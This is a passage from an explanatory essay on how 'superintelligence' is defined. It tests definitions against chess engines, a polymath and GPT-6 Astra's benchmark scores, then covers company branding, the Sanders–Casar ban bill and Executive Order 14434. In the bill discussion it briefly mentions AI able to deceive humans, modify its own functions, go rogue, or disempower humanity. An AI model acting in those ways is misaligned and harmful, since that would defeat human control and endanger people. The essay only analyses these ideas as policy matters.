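The chess program Stockfish beats every human player and would beat any team of them, even a committee of grandmasters. So in chess it passes both the individual and the collective standard, and on the figures above it also has the AI Futures Project's lead of twice the gap. But it fails every definition in the table, because chess is only one task.

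The definitions treat chess engines differently. Morris and colleagues put Stockfish at their top level of performance and call it "Superhuman Narrow AI". Genewein and colleagues explicitly rule out systems such as AlphaGo. In Chojecki's scheme, chess would be one family at most. A chess engine might count as superintelligent only under Merriam-Webster's looser definition.

### A polymath

Thomas Young, an English physician who died in 1829, showed that light behaves like a wave, explained how the eye focuses, and made early progress in deciphering Egyptian hieroglyphs. Few people have been so good at so many unrelated things. He couldn't be a superintelligence by any of these definitions, because they cover only AI and because no human can outperform all humans, including himself.

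A fairer comparison is a machine with exactly Young's abilities. It would be at the 99th percentile or above in several fields but would still lose to specialists. Jean-François Champollion got much further than Young with hieroglyphs, and many of Young's contemporaries must have been better at composing music or running a business. The machine would fail on breadth under every definition that requires it to beat the best person at each task, and it would have no chance against 20,000 experts.

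It does better if "all humans at most tasks" means comparing it with one person at a time. Like the machine with three scores of 8, it would beat a typical specialist at nearly everything outside the specialist's own subject. It might still lose to another polymath, so it probably wouldn't outperform everyone, but this reading leaves an uncomfortably small difference between a superintelligence and a very well-educated person.

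A more demanding case is a machine that equals the best specialist in every field but exceeds none of them. No human has come close to this. The AI Futures Project would put it at its expert-dominating level, below ASI, and Genewein and colleagues would put it in their unnamed space between AGI and ASI. Morris and colleagues would have to call it Exceptional, because it matches the best humans without outperforming them. In ordinary speech, people would probably call it a superintelligence without hesitating.

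### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Its results appear very uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, all of which humans solve, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

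The Tier 4 score is the share of problems that Astra solved, out of a corrected set of 43. It doesn't compare Astra with anybody. Mathematicians wrote the problems and worked out the answers, so in one sense humanity's score is already 100 per cent. But each author had a particular speciality, and it is very unlikely that any single mathematician could solve nearly all 43. Astra therefore probably outperforms every individual on this set, while people collectively have at least matched it. (They weren't infallible. Epoch AI's revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all the FrontierMath problems.)

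The problems also have definite answers that somebody already knew. Choosing a question worth years of work is a different skill, and it matters a good deal when comparing an AI system with an entire research field. A near-perfect score on Tier 4 is strong evidence that a system can solve hard math problems, but it can't show that Astra would outperform 20,000 experts over ten years.

ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with people on games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players, so Astra's 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that it solved 62.7 per cent of the games. The human figure of 100 per cent means that people have solved each of the games, though some of those people may have failed at others.

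The result also depends on what counts as the system. A language model needs a surrounding program, or *harness*, to show it the game and carry out its moves. The score of 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models. But a model with a helpful harness still counts when the question is whether some AI system can learn these games as well as people do, much as we let a scientist keep a notebook.

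Even a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would show only that Astra had roughly caught up with people. Because people can complete the test, it leaves little room for a machine to show that it is better than all of them. The test is therefore far more useful for finding a weakness than for proving superintelligence.

| | Chess engine | Machine with Young's abilities | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
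| Morris and colleagues | no, one task | no, specialists are better | not shown |
| AI 2027, as DIGIT reports it | no, one task | no, specialists are better | no, if it trails people at learning new games |
| Future of Life Institute's petition | no, one task | no, even one person at a time | not shown |
| Hardin's press release | no, one task | almost, one person at a time | unclear, as nobody has listed the tasks |
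| Chojecki | no, one family | no, expert teams are better | not shown, as neither score comes from a match against expert teams |
| AI Futures Project | no, despite the lead | no, no lead over the best | not shown, as neither test measures the gap |
| Genewein and colleagues | no, one domain | no, far too weak | no evidence at this scale |

The Standard score matters more than a single failed task under DeepMind's 2023 definition, because Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills. An unfamiliar game without instructions tests that ability fairly directly. If Astra needs OpenAI's own harness to learn such games as people do, it is hard to say that it outperforms everyone at learning.

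Critics would reject the label on broader grounds. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told CBS News in September 2026 that today's AI systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". The two benchmarks cover a small part of those capabilities, although her claim would be difficult to defend for mathematics alone after the Tier 4 results.

The scores are also changing quickly. The best result on the original Tier 4 problems was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025, and no model scored above 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026. Epoch AI now regards Tier 4 as saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. To find out whether a later model exceeds human ability by a wider margin, testers will need problems that no person has solved, and such problems have no human score for comparison.

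## Superintelligence in company names, bills and an executive order

Companies built teams and plans around superintelligence before there was an agreed test for it. In 2023 OpenAI used the word for a future technology that people would have to learn to control. By the autumn of 2026 SpaceX was reporting revenue from a "Super Intelligence" division, and the US government had adopted the same term for all AI.

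### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post on how to govern superintelligence, by which they meant future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The second comparison is with a large organisation instead of one person, much as Genewein and colleagues later compared AI with large groups of experts.

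Two months later OpenAI set up a research team to work out how to control such systems, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. In a note to the announcement, OpenAI explained that it wrote "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. The team lasted less than a year. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at building superintelligence "in the true sense of the word".

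In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced on the company's website that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They used the word for a product as well as a goal, although they had no such product to sell.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta gathered its AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. On an earnings call that July, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that superintelligence was coming "sooner rather than later". Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) defines the term as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" and says it was probably still years away.

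On the same day, Zuckerberg published a blog post about *personal superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have their own, so that people become more productive and spend "more time creating and connecting", as Duffy (2025) reports in *Meta's 'superintelligence' isn't here yet*. A machine that surpasses people in every way could presumably do much more, such as cure diseases, but the post mostly describes a very good assistant. Zuckerberg has been clear that Meta doesn't have personal superintelligence yet.

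In June 2025 Microsoft presented research as a path to "medical superintelligence". Its researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise in which a doctor or program asks questions, orders tests and names the disease. Microsoft's system diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 per cent.

The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and the journal chooses its cases because they are puzzling. In practice, a family doctor would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The gap is still large, but it is only a lead over unaided doctors in diagnosing rare problems. Morris and colleagues would call a system with that one skill narrow, however good it was.

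In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and always works for people. The word "humanist" describes whom the system serves and doesn't specify how intelligent it is. In the same announcement he described medical superintelligence as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis and skill at planning care. Nearly every other definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform experts.

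| Phrase | First used by the company | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "superintelligence" | by 2023 | a future technology to control, later a goal |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | a goal and the only planned product |
| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | 2025 | a future product for individuals |
| Microsoft's "medical superintelligence" | 2025 | a goal in one field, with a working research system as a step towards it |
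| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | 2025 | a goal, with limits on what the company will build |

None of these phrases names an existing ability.

### Why companies chose the word

Some people who use the word plainly believe in superintelligence. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Sutskever started a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. Belief explains Meta's use of the word less well, since the company had just had trouble with a large model called Llama 4 and, as Duffy notes, was coming from behind its competitors.

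The name may also have helped Meta hire researchers for the new laboratory. It recruited from OpenAI, Google and Apple, and its hires included Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and Gross from Safe Superintelligence. Tech Brew (2025) mentions nine-figure pay packages. A researcher who can earn a fortune at any of several companies may well choose by what the company is trying to build, and superintelligence sounds like a more ambitious goal than better advertising. But an outsider can't tell how much the name influenced their decisions and how much the money did.

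The word might also attract investors. They reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product, although they were also paying for Sutskever's reputation. The rise of around 10 per cent in Meta's shares after the July 2025 call is poor evidence, because the company also reported earnings of $7.14 a share when analysts had expected $5.88. Duffy quotes an analyst who attributes the rise to AI's contribution to revenue.

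Companies rarely use the word in their official filings, where one might expect it to be common if they chose it mainly for investors. Caporal, in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, reports that the investment site The Motley Fool counted uses of five terms, including "AGI" and "superintelligence", in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Between January 2023 and mid-October 2026, only 29 companies used any of the terms about their own business. Of 515 large companies, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used one of the five terms.

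Investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing, so lawyers check the wording closely. The low count suggests that most companies have been unwilling to make formal claims about superintelligence, whatever their executives say in interviews. Meta's annual report, as Caporal summarises it, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. This definition is weaker than the one from the earnings call because it omits the words "in every way".

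Another explanation is that "AGI" has become less useful as a name for what companies are trying to build. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but other companies define it differently, and Altman complained in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". A company that has promised to build AGI also needs a new goal once people start saying that AGI exists. By September 2026, Brockman thought that GPT-6 Astra might qualify as AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had posted that "AGI has arrived".

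The term "AGI" had also acquired legal consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, some of Microsoft's rights depended on when a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whereas anyone could talk about superintelligence without a panel's confirmation.

Companies had several reasons for using the word "superintelligence", and the mix probably differed between them. OpenAI was writing about superintelligence in 2023, before the term "AGI" had worn out, so that change can't explain the early uses. It fits the later spread better. Of the 29 companies in The Motley Fool's count, 21 started using "AGI" or "superintelligence" after June 2025. The count doesn't separate the two terms, however, so it can't show that companies replaced one with the other.

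### A bill to ban it

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that some British legislators want one too.

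A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means a court dissolves it. With penalties this severe, it matters what counts as superintelligence, and the sponsors changed their description of it within three weeks. The earlier version is in a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later one is in their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

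| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | "match or exceed" humans | "exceeds" humans |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | included | not mentioned |
| Alternative test | able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | able "to destroy or disempower humanity" |

A court would go by the text of the law, not by a summary, but a few words can greatly change a summary's meaning. "Match or exceed" across a broad range of tasks describes AGI at least as well as superintelligence. If GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Brockman said it might be, the sponsors had proposed to ban a product that OpenAI released on the day of the announcement.

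The later wording drops "match", so its performance test might no longer cover a machine that only equalled the best specialists.

Like Dictionary.com's entry, both versions omit which humans the machine has to outperform. If the comparison is with typical people, a language model that knows more law, medicine and chemistry than the average adult may already be close to meeting the definition. This ambiguity is tolerable in a dictionary, but American courts can strike down a criminal law when ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

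The alternative test is stranger because it doesn't mention intelligence. Suppose an army connected a simple program to its nuclear missiles and set it to launch them all whenever sensors detected an attack. The program could arguably destroy humanity, so if it counted as AI, it would be a superintelligence under the wording of 23 September, even though it couldn't hold a conversation or play chess. The earlier wording avoided this by requiring the system to *plan* humanity's disempowerment, which takes some intelligence.

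Together, the two tests define something like an AI too powerful for people to allow. Casar described the bill in nearly the same terms, saying it would stop anyone from building AI "too powerful for humans to control". That is a reasonable concern for a legislator, and power may be easier to recognise than intelligence. But this definition makes a likely consequence of superintelligence part of its meaning, as Stephen Fry did when he called superintelligence uncontrollable by definition.

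The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Read loosely, "deceive humans" would cover many existing chatbots. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors must intend a narrower reading. Other advanced AI development would have to wait until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written the detailed rules.

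Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already put a definition of "artificial superintelligence" into a 2025 bill, S. 2938. The definition includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. A system that could answer any question but acted only when prompted might not meet it. For "advanced" AI, the bill instead sets a threshold of more than 10²⁶ calculations during training. An inspector can check that number, but it measures how much computation went into training a system rather than how capable the system is.

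### An order to rename AI

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump said that "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake" and that US documents would use "super" from then on. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that aren't statutes. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* contains the order's full text.

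The order's opening section says that the best systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". It argues that current technology far exceeds what people imagined when the field was named seventy years ago. It also says that the best systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they help Americans achieve what was previously impossible.

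That passage concerns the most advanced systems, but the order's definition covers all artificial intelligence. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

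An email filter qualifies as Super Intelligence under the order because people give it the objective of catching junk, it predicts which messages are junk, and it moves them to another folder. A chess program and the software that recommends the next film also qualify. The statute doesn't compare the machine with anybody or set a level of ability it must reach, whereas every earlier definition, even Merriam-Webster's permissive one, requires a superintelligence to surpass someone or at least to be extraordinary.

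Trump's complaint about "artificial" has some basis. The word can mean "fake", as in "artificial flowers", and researchers have disliked it too. In the 1980s the philosopher John Haugeland suggested that "synthetic intelligence" would be better, because a synthetic diamond is a real diamond that someone has made, while an imitation diamond is only glass. But Trump's argument supports only the claim that the intelligence is real. An email filter can have real but limited intelligence and still be less intelligent than the person who reads the email.

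People may also read "super intelligence" differently when it is written as two words, because "super" on its own can mean "excellent", as in "a super idea". A "super intelligence" could then simply be an excellent one, without implying a comparison with humans. Trump may have had roughly this in mind, since he told the General Assembly that the new name "sounds much better, it is much better".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces the change of term under the words "Ushering in Super Intelligence", which suggests that the technology has arrived as well as the name. In Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, officials say the new term recognises the "immense opportunity" of the technology and reflects American leadership in it.

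Critics see the name as an attempt to make an unpopular technology popular. Hindustan Times says AI has a branding problem, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) criticises the government for now calling the technology "by the name its sellers prefer". It adds that Trump's accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares in August. The purchase is a fair reason to question his interests, but it doesn't show why he chose the name.

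Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* makes a different criticism, that Trump seemed not to know that "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning among AI researchers. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* warns that ordinary users who hear a chatbot described as superintelligent may assume it knows better than they do and check its answers less carefully. That seems plausible, though nobody has yet shown that the new name has this effect.

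### What the order changed

The executive order changed very little in law. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't alter any statute, place obligations on private companies or contain a penalty. It also doesn't require agencies to rewrite old regulations or contracts. So the order doesn't require any company to use the term in its financial reports or anywhere else.

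Trump himself went further on 8 October, posting that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", without naming any consequence. Arnold & Porter advise companies to watch their wording when they apply for federal contracts, because under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, has already announced that it is updating its communications. Mondaq's article warns that federal language could diverge from state laws and international standards, which still refer to AI.

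The request for a new legal definition may be the more important part of the order, though only Congress can put the definition into law. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one. Arnold & Porter were still waiting for it on 2 November. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, so the deadline could pass without the public learning what he proposed.

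Kratsios has to propose a definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1", the passage about advanced systems. If he takes that literally, "Super Intelligence" will no longer include email filters and film recommendations. He must also say whether the new definition should replace the old one in existing statutes. If Congress adopted a narrower definition in all of them, simple systems could fall outside laws that now cover them. Keeping the old definition would avoid this problem, but "Super Intelligence" would still include email filters.

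Some companies adopted the term at once. Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI, the AI business he had put into SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI, and Huang began to use the phrase in public, as Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. SpaceX's next results had a "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment with revenue of $7.6 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips*. The term here names an existing business, which runs the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity. The rental income doesn't depend on how intelligent the customers' programs are.

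In CNBC's comparison of that autumn's earnings calls, as summarised by Tom's Guide, Musk and Zuckerberg switched to "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet stayed with "AI". But *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026) reports that Musk still used both terms on Tesla's call of 21 October, when he said that the company's humanoid robot was not yet using any advanced "AI or SI". Microsoft kept "AI" on its call but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders.

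문 attributes the change to pressure from Trump. The timing supports this for Musk, who had no obvious technical reason to rename a company that October. The explanation is less convincing for Zuckerberg. EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026) notes that Meta had been talking about superintelligence for more than a year. Probably only the abbreviation was new, but it matters because "SI" could now mean either what Meta hopes to build or, in the government's usage, the AI it already has.

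### One sentence under three definitions

In his UN speech Trump also said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The meaning of that promise depends on whose definition the listener uses.

| Definition | What Trump promises to encourage | Would an email filter qualify? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | AI of any kind | yes | yes, for decades |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | no | disputed, depending on which humans |
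| Bostrom, 2014 | an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | no | not shown |

The sentence describes ordinary industrial policy if "superintelligence" is used as the order defines it, and most governments would agree with it. If the bill's definition is used, the president has promised to encourage something whose makers should go to prison under the bill. If Bostrom's is used, he has promised to help bring about an intellect that might be impossible to control, although Bostrom's definition leaves open whether it would be dangerous.

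Casar took the word in the bill's sense. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he cited experts' warnings that superintelligence could cause an enormous number of deaths, whether people misused it or it went rogue, and complained that Trump "says he wants to encourage it". Trump was probably talking about AI in general, because he announced the new name in the same speech, so Casar's reply is partly a misunderstanding. But his concern still applies, because Trump went on to say that he would not rein the technology in, and that includes the most powerful AI.

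The meaning of Zuckerberg's aim to bring personalised superintelligence to everyone, which he repeated on Meta's autumn call, also depends on the definition. Under the order's definition, Meta achieved this long ago, when it started choosing what each user sees on Facebook. Under the bill's definition, what he plans may be a crime. It is an ambition for the future only under a definition close to Bostrom's, which is evidently how Zuckerberg means it.

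The new vocabulary is also awkward for officials. Under the order, an agency reporting on the Sanders and Casar bill would have to write "Super Intelligence" for AI, and then explain that the bill bans only the kinds of "Super Intelligence" that are superintelligent.
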